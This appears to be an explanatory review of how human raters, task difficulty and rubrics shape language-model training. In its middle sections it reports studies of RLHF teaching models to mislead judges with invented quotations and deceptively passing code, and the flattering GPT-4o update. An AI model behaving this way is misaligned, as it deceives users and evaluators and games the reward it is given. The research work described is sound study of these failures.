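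The reward model still favoured length more than people did. The researchers asked people to make small improvements to summaries, then tested how often the reward model scored the improved version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the improved version. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, a gap hidden by the overall figures. Light training against an earlier reward model improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse even as their scores kept rising.

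### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and unsure in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

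The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer in the hesitant ones. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their count is an imperfect standard.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason crowdworkers miss factual errors. In a related experiment, the researchers included some answers to a different question, and crowdworkers marked these down more than 97% of the time. They were paying attention, but checking a fact takes far more work than noticing that an answer is off topic. When other crowdworkers gave each answer a single quality score, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did.

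Hosking and colleagues found that answers that sounded more assertive tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The evidence is weak, since the models differ in many other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

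For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in 12 ways that varied in length, accuracy and quality of English, including some with deliberate errors. One of the bad answers about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The crowd raters were 377 people with excellent records on Mechanical Turk, who had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. The 20 "experts" had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

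The table shows Elo ratings, which come from chess and work like Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. An answer with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
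| About three major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts and GPT-4 did the opposite. Asking the crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately didn't solve the problem. For accuracy alone, they rated short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct ones at 963, which means they were almost equally likely to prefer either. The experts rated them at 787 and 1040.

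Wu and Aji deliberately left out questions that required specialised knowledge. Raters needed no specialist training, for example, to doubt that ten cups of coffee would calm someone down. The experts' advantage therefore probably came from reading more carefully. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison and judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. Each type of answer therefore appeared in about 30 comparisons, and gaps of less than 100 points could easily be chance.

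### What professionals notice

Translation is a better test of professional skill because crowdworkers and professionals have done the same task. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had both groups score translations from 0 to 6 while seeing the surrounding document. A separate group of professionals marked every error, and major errors counted five times as much as most minor ones. The researchers compared ten Chinese-to-English translations of 2,000 short passages, two by humans and eight by machines. The table shows four of the ten, with ranks in brackets.

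| Translation | Crowdworkers' score | Professionals' score | Professionals' error count, weighted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| THUNLP, a machine system | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B, a machine system | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest, clearly ahead of the best machine translation. The crowdworkers saw no such lead, and their top choice was a system that the professionals ranked seventh. Each of the crowd's scores is an average over 2,000 passages, so individual mistakes should mostly have cancelled out. The remaining error is one that the crowdworkers shared. They did better on translations from English into German, ranking the three human translations first, second and fifth,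 while the professionals ranked them first, second and third.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites an earlier study with a similar result across 11 languages. Crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and made very few corrections. The suggested explanation is that people without knowledge of translation don't notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another. Training a model on their scores would therefore do little to teach it those differences. However, professional translators may favour the habits of their own profession, which would raise their scores for human translations.

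Trained writers also notice things that other readers miss. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked people to compare passages imitating well-known authors without knowing who or what had written them. When the AI worked only from a prompt, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the passages written by people, while lay readers had mixed opinions. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI's passages, and lay readers moved in the same direction. The trained readers had therefore disliked something in the earlier AI passages that many lay readers either didn't notice or didn't mind, and weren't simply hostile to AI. However, the model improved by training on books rather than ratings, so the study doesn't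 show what a model would learn from either group's choices.

### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. One small model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. People judged answers from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

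The reward came from reward models and program tests, not from these judges. For the stories, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LM Arena, and another on the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments with no time limit. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

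| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers people approved | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

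The models' accuracy barely changed. In the second row, people were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than chance. The story model became better at inventing quotations and statistics, and it contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers fooled people far less often.

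*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reviews the code and casts serious doubt on the story results. The stories were cut so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the stories. The reviewers repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and some smaller fixes, and gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned more reward while becoming less accurate. The original team told the reviewers that the limited information was meant to be realistic, since human judges often have to work without the full text.

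Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and used no human judges. They also found that training on the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that task. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary RLHF.

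A reward model without access to the story is much like a rater who doesn't know the tax rule, because it can score only how convincing an argument sounds. Training with that reward model produced persuasive arguments, while training with one that had the full text produced more correct answers. This fits the idea that a better-informed judge leads to a more truthful model. But the reviewers also gave the full text to the model being trained, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the better-informed judge.

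### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

A rater can also reward an answer for agreeing with her. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that, in existing preference data, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

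More recent work suggests that this pressure is weaker and less uniform than it sounds. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded the answers in three public preference datasets, accounting for whether the user was right. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where the user deserved agreement. The effect also varied with the subject, the user's openness and how the dataset's creators collected the choices. Still, a small average preference for agreement could have a large effect on a model if training optimises hard for it.

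The best-known case is the update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also included new uses of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

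Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. The episode can be a good argument for listening to experts, but these experts were staff who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, not specialists in a subject. They also hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy directly.

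Another weakness of user ratings is that users usually give them before seeing the consequences of the advice. If ChatGPT tells Anna that her plan sounds great and there is no hurry, she may well give it a thumbs-up in 2026. She would discover the problem only if the sale slipped past August 2027, long after her rating had gone into training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI concedes that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. An expert rater would help Anna by knowing the rule, but any rater with no stake in her plans, expert or not, would be less tempted to reward the flattery.

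### When the rater is an expert

Expertise doesn't remove these problems. The people Wen and colleagues hired were already fairly skilled, but a few minutes weren't enough for them. Most of the story judges described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programming judges were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. A tax attorney with three minutes to judge a reply based on 30 documents would probably fall back on how the reply sounds too. Wen and colleagues point out that they didn't compare more and less capable judges, so their study can't show how much additional skill would have helped.

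The experts in Wu and Aji's study were biased towards longer answers, though less strongly than the other judges, and tended to favour whichever answer came second. They also had trouble spotting spelling and grammar mistakes. Their choices agreed with the crowd's only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.08), but low agreement doesn't show which group was right.

Annotators' time and tools may matter as much as their knowledge. At Skywork AI, most of the gain from human annotators came from letting them use search engines and language models. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, motivated annotators and carefully combining several people's judgements as a partial remedy. A lab that hires experts but rushes them may pay far more than it would for crowdsourced labels and still get many of the same errors.

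The larger gap in the evidence is that most of these studies compare what people choose, while a lab needs to know what a model learns from those choices. An ablation could measure this by having experts and crowdworkers judge the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions and the same amount of time, and then training one copy of a model on each group's choices. Few studies come close to this design.

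*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset covering 5,323 prompts in which workers with different levels of expertise gave four judgements on each pair of answers. Researchers could use it to train separate reward models on the more and less expert judgements. *ResponseRank* instead used it to test whether a reward model improves when it also learns how strongly a rater prefers an answer.

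*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained models using feedback from an "expert" that was itself a language model. Written feedback improved the reward models built on Qwen3-8B, a small model, over several rounds. With Anthropic's stronger Haiku 4.5, adding the feedback to the prompt generally worked no better than asking the model to grade the answers without it. The study covers only two tasks and two sets of models, and a human expert such as a tax attorney might have known things that Haiku didn't.

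*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that in many cases existing reward models already judge better than non-expert raters, so only the best human judgements can improve them further. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues found something similar in translation, where some automatic measures of quality outperformed crowdworkers. If this holds more widely, raters will have to know more as models improve, which is a problem for labs that want to keep using quick votes from ordinary raters on questions of fact. Experts' votes may not be good enough either, because an expert who judges by length and confidence teaches the reward model to do the same.

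## Whether hard tasks teach what easy ones cannot

Whom to hire and how hard to make the tasks are separate choices, even though a lab that buys a task like Surge AI's tax assignments gets both a tax expert's knowledge and a long, complicated task.

The model's pass rate determines whether a task is the right difficulty for training, however hard a person finds it. Anna's question was too hard for Astra and too easy for Opus.

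### The arithmetic of pass rates

GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. Suppose each attempt simply passes or fails, and the model passes with probability *p*. The chance that *G* attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model's pass rate on a task is 2%, it has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 6%, and the lab would need 1,000 attempts, on average, to see one success.

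| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts | In 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, also work out how much a mixed group teaches. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the size of the update is proportional to

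$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards, scored 1 or 0, is 0.5 when the attempts split evenly and about 0.12 when one attempt in 64 succeeds. The lone success gets an advantage of +7.9, but it is only one attempt. The update for the whole task is about a quarter as large as for an even split, assuming successes and failures differ by the same amount in both cases.

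Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would teach the model nothing on a given try. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%, mostly because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and had never solved another 4.0%.

With partial credit, a failed attempt that meets three of a rubric's ten criteria earns a reward of 0.3, and one that meets six earns 0.6. GRPO can use this difference to train the model even though neither attempt completed the task. A lab that grades with rubrics can therefore train on harder tasks than one that records only a pass or a failure.

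### How builders choose the difficulty

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The two rules are roughly equivalent, since a task with a 2% pass rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

A pass rate of zero is harder to interpret. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, its true pass rate could still be as high as 4.6%, or the task could be impossible. One founder would keep such a task only if another annotator had solved it blind. For Anna's folder of documents, that annotator would have to know tax law, so very hard tasks need one expert to write them and another to check that they can be solved.

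Interviewees also wanted a spread of difficulties. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable once the model has improved on the others. For the same reason, another wanted tasks that draw on common skills. Once the pass rate on a task reaches about 70%, a lab might discard it and move on to harder ones. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a task at 70% still produces an update about 92% as large as one at 50%. The lab would more likely drop it because the model can gain at most 30 more points on it, and the same compute could go to a task with more room for improvement.

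These rules assume that the lab knows each problem's pass rate, but measuring it reliably takes more attempts than most labs would want to run. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a very small model on 1,023 mathematics problems and labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. When they did this twice with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems labelled hard in either round were labelled hard in both. They project that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem.

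Poor measurement can also make a hard task look unlearnable. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reported that some hard tasks stay unlearned even though the model occasionally solves them, and attributed this to flaws in how the model represents them. Chakma and colleagues found that the model does improve on these tasks, at about a third of the rate for the tasks the earlier study called learnable. They also examined 218 problems that the selection rule had excluded because the model earned no reward on them in training. With 128 more attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

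### Experiments that disagree about "hard"

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a dataset a lab should use if it can afford only a tenth. They ranked about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems by how often each model solved them, then trained copies of each model with GRPO on different tenths. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on new problems.

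| Problems used for training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time, and the easiest problems were nearly useless for the two Qwen models. But a model trained on randomly chosen problems would have scored only one to five points lower than one trained on the hardest tenth. For Llama, which started out much weaker, even the easiest tenth worked nearly as well as the other selections. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on the hardest problems improved on a much harder competition, where it answered one more of the 15 questions correctly.

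*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its experiments with two small Qwen models specialised in mathematics, problems of medium difficulty helped most and hard ones helped least. Training on only the easy and medium problems produced better results than training on the full dataset, so adding the hard ones did harm.

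"Hard" means different things in the two studies. In the second, a hard problem is one the model failed eight times out of eight before training. The hardest tenth of problems in Pikus and colleagues' experiment still gave mixed results in 30% to 55% of training steps, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 21% for the easiest tenth. Many of the problems in that hardest tenth would count as medium in the second study. Both results fit the view that a model learns most from tasks it often fails but can sometimes solve.

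Training on problems beyond that range can harm the model because a rare success may be a fluke. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with just the number 40, which happened to be correct, and gave no reasoning. GRPO gives such an attempt a very large advantage, so the model learns to skip the reasoning. When the researchers trained on one problem at a time, easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved the model's accuracy. Hard ones sometimes helped, but many left accuracy much lower, in some cases below where it started. The danger is probably smaller for a tax assignment with a dozen criteria, which is harder to pass by luck than a question whose answer is a single number.

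Matching tasks to the model can help a lot when most of the available tasks are unsuitable. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) trained a model to write code in programming languages that have little training data. The model scored 68.6% after training on tasks chosen for their difficulty and 52.2% after training on random ones. A lab can also change a task instead of discarding it. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 595 of 5,586 mathematics problems in all 64 attempts. It then trained the model on those 595 problems by giving it privileged information, which is help available only during training.

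### Simulated workplaces

The environments that labs now buy are very different from grade-school problems. The best-known public experiment on one comes from Surge AI, which sells such environments and employs all six of the paper's authors, including Edwin Chen. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts. The model plays a customer support agent with 23 tools and access to over 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and company policies. Experts wrote the tasks and the grading criteria.

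The records are realistic in ways that lead models to make mistakes. In one task, the model must find every November order for a product, but the search tool returns at most ten results. GPT-5.2 got exactly ten, the earliest from 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. A human employee would probably suspect there were more.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks, with 16 attempts each time. A language model graded the attempts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. One pass through the tasks raised the share of held-out tasks on which the model met every criterion from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved on three outside benchmarks:

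| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service in another simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 software applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting, because tasks such as grading coursework have little to do with selling computer parts. The experiment shows that a large model can learn something general from 1,000 expert-made tasks. It doesn't show that the tasks had to be realistic or made by experts, because Mehta and colleagues left for future work a comparison with a cheaper environment that has synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics and fewer kinds of records. The expert-made tasks were only moderately hard for GLM 4.6, which already passed a quarter of them.

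In *Echoverse*, a small-scale comparison from Microsoft, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built a shallow and a deep imitation of each of two websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face. The shallow versions had short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep versions an early action changed what the model could do later, much as a booking depends on dates chosen several screens earlier. They trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts in each version, then tested the copies on the real sites.

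| Training | Success on Allrecipes | Success on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| None in these environments | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow environments | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| Deep environments | 85.0% | 65.0% |

Each site has only a few dozen tasks, so five points on Allrecipes amounts to one or two tasks. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face is more convincing, although the two sets of training examples weren't matched one for one. Pandya and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that training in shallow environments can be worse than no training, not as an estimate of how much depth helps.

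*Echoverse* also separates complexity from expertise better than CoreCraft does, because AI agents built the environments under human supervision. Some agents wrote the software and the tasks, and others tested and repaired them. On an imitation holiday rental site, for example, a faulty control for the number of guests had made many bookings impossible. After two rounds of repairs, a model trained on that site's tasks scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%, though the test tasks had changed along with the site.

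The number of environments mattered too. When the training set grew from 6,400 to about 20,000 examples with no new environments, success rose only from 54.8% to 55.6% on one test of real websites and fell from 40.1% to 37.2% on another. Adding new environments kept improving the results. A lab with a fixed budget might therefore do better with a few hundred tasks in each of ten good environments than with thousands in one.

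But some of the useful environments were narrow. Pandya and colleagues noticed that their model struggled with date pickers, the small calendars on booking sites, so they generated 100 web pages for practising this one control. Training on these pages and similar ones for search filters raised success on unfamiliar kinds of date picker from 34.0% to 57.3%, and on one of the tests of real websites from 29.5% to 34.3%. Practising a single step in many forms can evidently help with whole tasks, which is a point in favour of simpler material.

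### Easy training, hard tests

If easy tasks taught models to do hard ones, labs could save a great deal on experts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with questions ranging from primary school science to university physics. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

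$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Each term is accuracy on hard questions. If an untrained model gets 50% of them right, a model trained on hard questions gets 60%, and a model trained on easy questions gets 58%, then the share recovered is 8 of the 10 points, or 80%.

For Llama 2 70B, training on easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the benefit of training on hard data. The share was smaller when the gap in difficulty was very large. On university science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Easy data often gave better results than hard data after accounting for cost. If hard questions cost twice as much to label, or have twice the error rate (20% rather than 10%, say), a lab can improve a model's performance on hard questions more by buying easy training data.

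Hase and colleagues conclude from these results that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim to have taught it new skills. Third-grade science questions can't teach university physics, and the training used only about ten examples in the prompt or 160 examples for light adjustments to the model. The share recovered can also be high when the gain is small, if hard data didn't help much either.

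Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are much less optimistic. They took the scores of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question. The probability that a model answers correctly is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a model and a question in place of the two competitors. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on demonstrations from one level, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. Over larger gaps it helped less and sometimes made the model worse, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

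The disagreement comes partly from how each group measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures barely correlate with what models find difficult, so many questions that people label "hard" are easy for models. This is a problem for anyone who sells tasks by how much they would challenge a professional. The training also differed. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights over five passes through a single difficulty level, which may do more damage than a few examples in a prompt. Their hardest level also probably has a higher rate of wrong answer keys than the others.

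The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method improved results on the hard problems except plain imitation of demonstrations, the method Kordi and colleagues used. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks improved performance on tasks the model had never seen in training as much as on those it had practised, with success on a single attempt rising from 44% to 77%. The same study warns that GRPO concentrates on tasks the model can already partly solve and neglects the hardest ones.

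Nobody has found a level of difficulty that works for everything. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a weaker model attempts problems and a stronger one guides it. It found that training only on grade-school problems or only on extremely hard ones generally gave worse results than training on a varied mixture. Barber and Denain's interviewees also recommend a varied mixture.

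### What a thousand examples can do

Three well-known experiments suggest that the amount of data matters less than its selection. *LIMA* (2023), a project led by Meta, trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen question-and-answer pairs, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts. The researchers proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that training on example answers mainly teaches it what style to answer in.

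Two projects from 2025 extended the idea to reasoning. *s1* selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by Google's Gemini. The resulting model was about as good at competition mathematics as one trained on the whole pool, and clearly better than one trained on 1,000 random questions. *LIMO* got similar results with about 800 problems. Both projects favoured problems that other models found hard, so they are better evidence for careful selection than for easy data.

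*LIMO* also trained an older Qwen model of the same size on its examples. The older model, whose pretraining had covered much less mathematics, did far worse. This is good evidence that the examples drew out an ability the newer model already had. Du and colleagues' success with 50 solutions from a reasoning model fits the same explanation. A lab could reasonably expect a thousand good examples to teach a model how to structure tax advice, but not to teach it the tax code, because they would cover only a tiny part of it.

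### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Researchers disagree more about whether reinforcement learning on hard tasks can add abilities. They often test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate on a task from 2% to 60%. Success on a single attempt rises by 58 points, but the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. The model has become far more reliable at something it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* questions whether training adds abilities because it found this pattern, with models that lacked the training catching up when they had enough attempts.

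Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) looked for an exception under controlled conditions in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained tiny models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then used GRPO to train copies of these models on problems of different lengths.

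Reinforcement learning extended what these models could do, but only when the training problems were at the edge of their ability. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, it improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, whatever the training problems were. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had seen. Training problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the model almost never solved, were too hard to produce such gains.

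The model also needed some earlier exposure to the subject. Zhang and colleagues moved the same arithmetic to a new context, for example from zoo animals to teachers in schools. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when 0.1% or less of the pretraining data came from the new context, but with 1% it worked even on the longest problems. The models had only 100 million parameters, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to frontier models.

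Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new depends on what the model can do beforehand. Applied to Anna's question, her three cases look like this:

| What the model can do before training | Example | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes completes the task | It occasionally warns Anna about August 2027 | Reinforcement learning on the task itself |
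| Can do each step but almost never the whole task | It knows the residence rule and can count the months, but never connects them to a delayed sale | Some worked examples or partial credit, then reinforcement learning |
| Can't do one of the steps | It has never learned the residence rule | Text or demonstrations that teach the rule |

Qu tested the middle case on three small models. Some could carry out every step reliably but failed to improve with reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of examples that combined the steps was enough to start the learning.

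This suggests that a lab should test a model on the parts of a hard task before paying for more tasks like it. If the model lacks a fact, the lab may be able to teach it more cheaply with a tax handbook than with a simulated office. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they used part of a fixed compute budget for further next-token training on material close to the target tasks. On the hardest problems, this beat using the whole budget for reinforcement learning by 10.8 points.

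CoreCraft's results on Toolathlon give a hint of which case a large model falls into. Mehta and colleagues ran each of the benchmark's 108 tasks three times. After training, the share that GLM 4.6 solved at least once rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, and the share it solved all three times rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. The larger gain was in reliability, as one would expect if training mostly drew out existing skills. But three attempts are too few to tell whether the original model would have solved the newly solved tasks if given 128.

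## Whether experts or models should write the grading criteria

CoreCraft's experts wrote both its tasks and its grading criteria, but a lab could divide the work differently. A tax attorney could write a good reply to Anna and have a language model turn it into a rubric, or a model could write both the reply and the rubric for almost nothing. How much the lab would lose by using a model depends on whether the attorney is valuable for knowing the right answer or for knowing how to grade other people's answers.

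### From a checklist to a reward

The usual formula appears in a study from the data company Scale AI, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*. A judge model reads an attempt and marks each criterion *j* as met (*c* = 1) or not met (*c* = 0). The reward is the weighted share of the *k* criteria that the attempt meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

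One of the study's medical questions is about a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard calculation gives 780 units of sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows a shortened rubric with the study's weights and three invented replies. All three replies calculate the 780 units correctly. Reply A recommends giving all of it at once, reply B recommends 150 without saying why, and reply C explains the danger well but recommends 450.

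| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: calculates the full requirement | 1.0 | Met | Met | Met |
| Essential: recommends about 150 units in four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Important: explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Pitfall: avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met | Met |
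| **Reward** | | **0.28** | **0.81** | **0.72** |

Reply C gets the dose wrong and still earns almost as much as reply B, because the formula lets good explanations make up for a serious mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by setting the whole reward to zero if an attempt fails any essential criterion. Replies A and C would then earn nothing. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to decide which criteria are essential as well as what to check.

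Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the attempt a single score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better overall than adding up the weights, and they used it to compare rubrics written by humans with those written by models.

### Physicians' criteria against a model's

That comparison used HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in several ways on 3,500 of the conversations and set aside another 1,000 for testing.

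| How the model learned | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's score from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, but the judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

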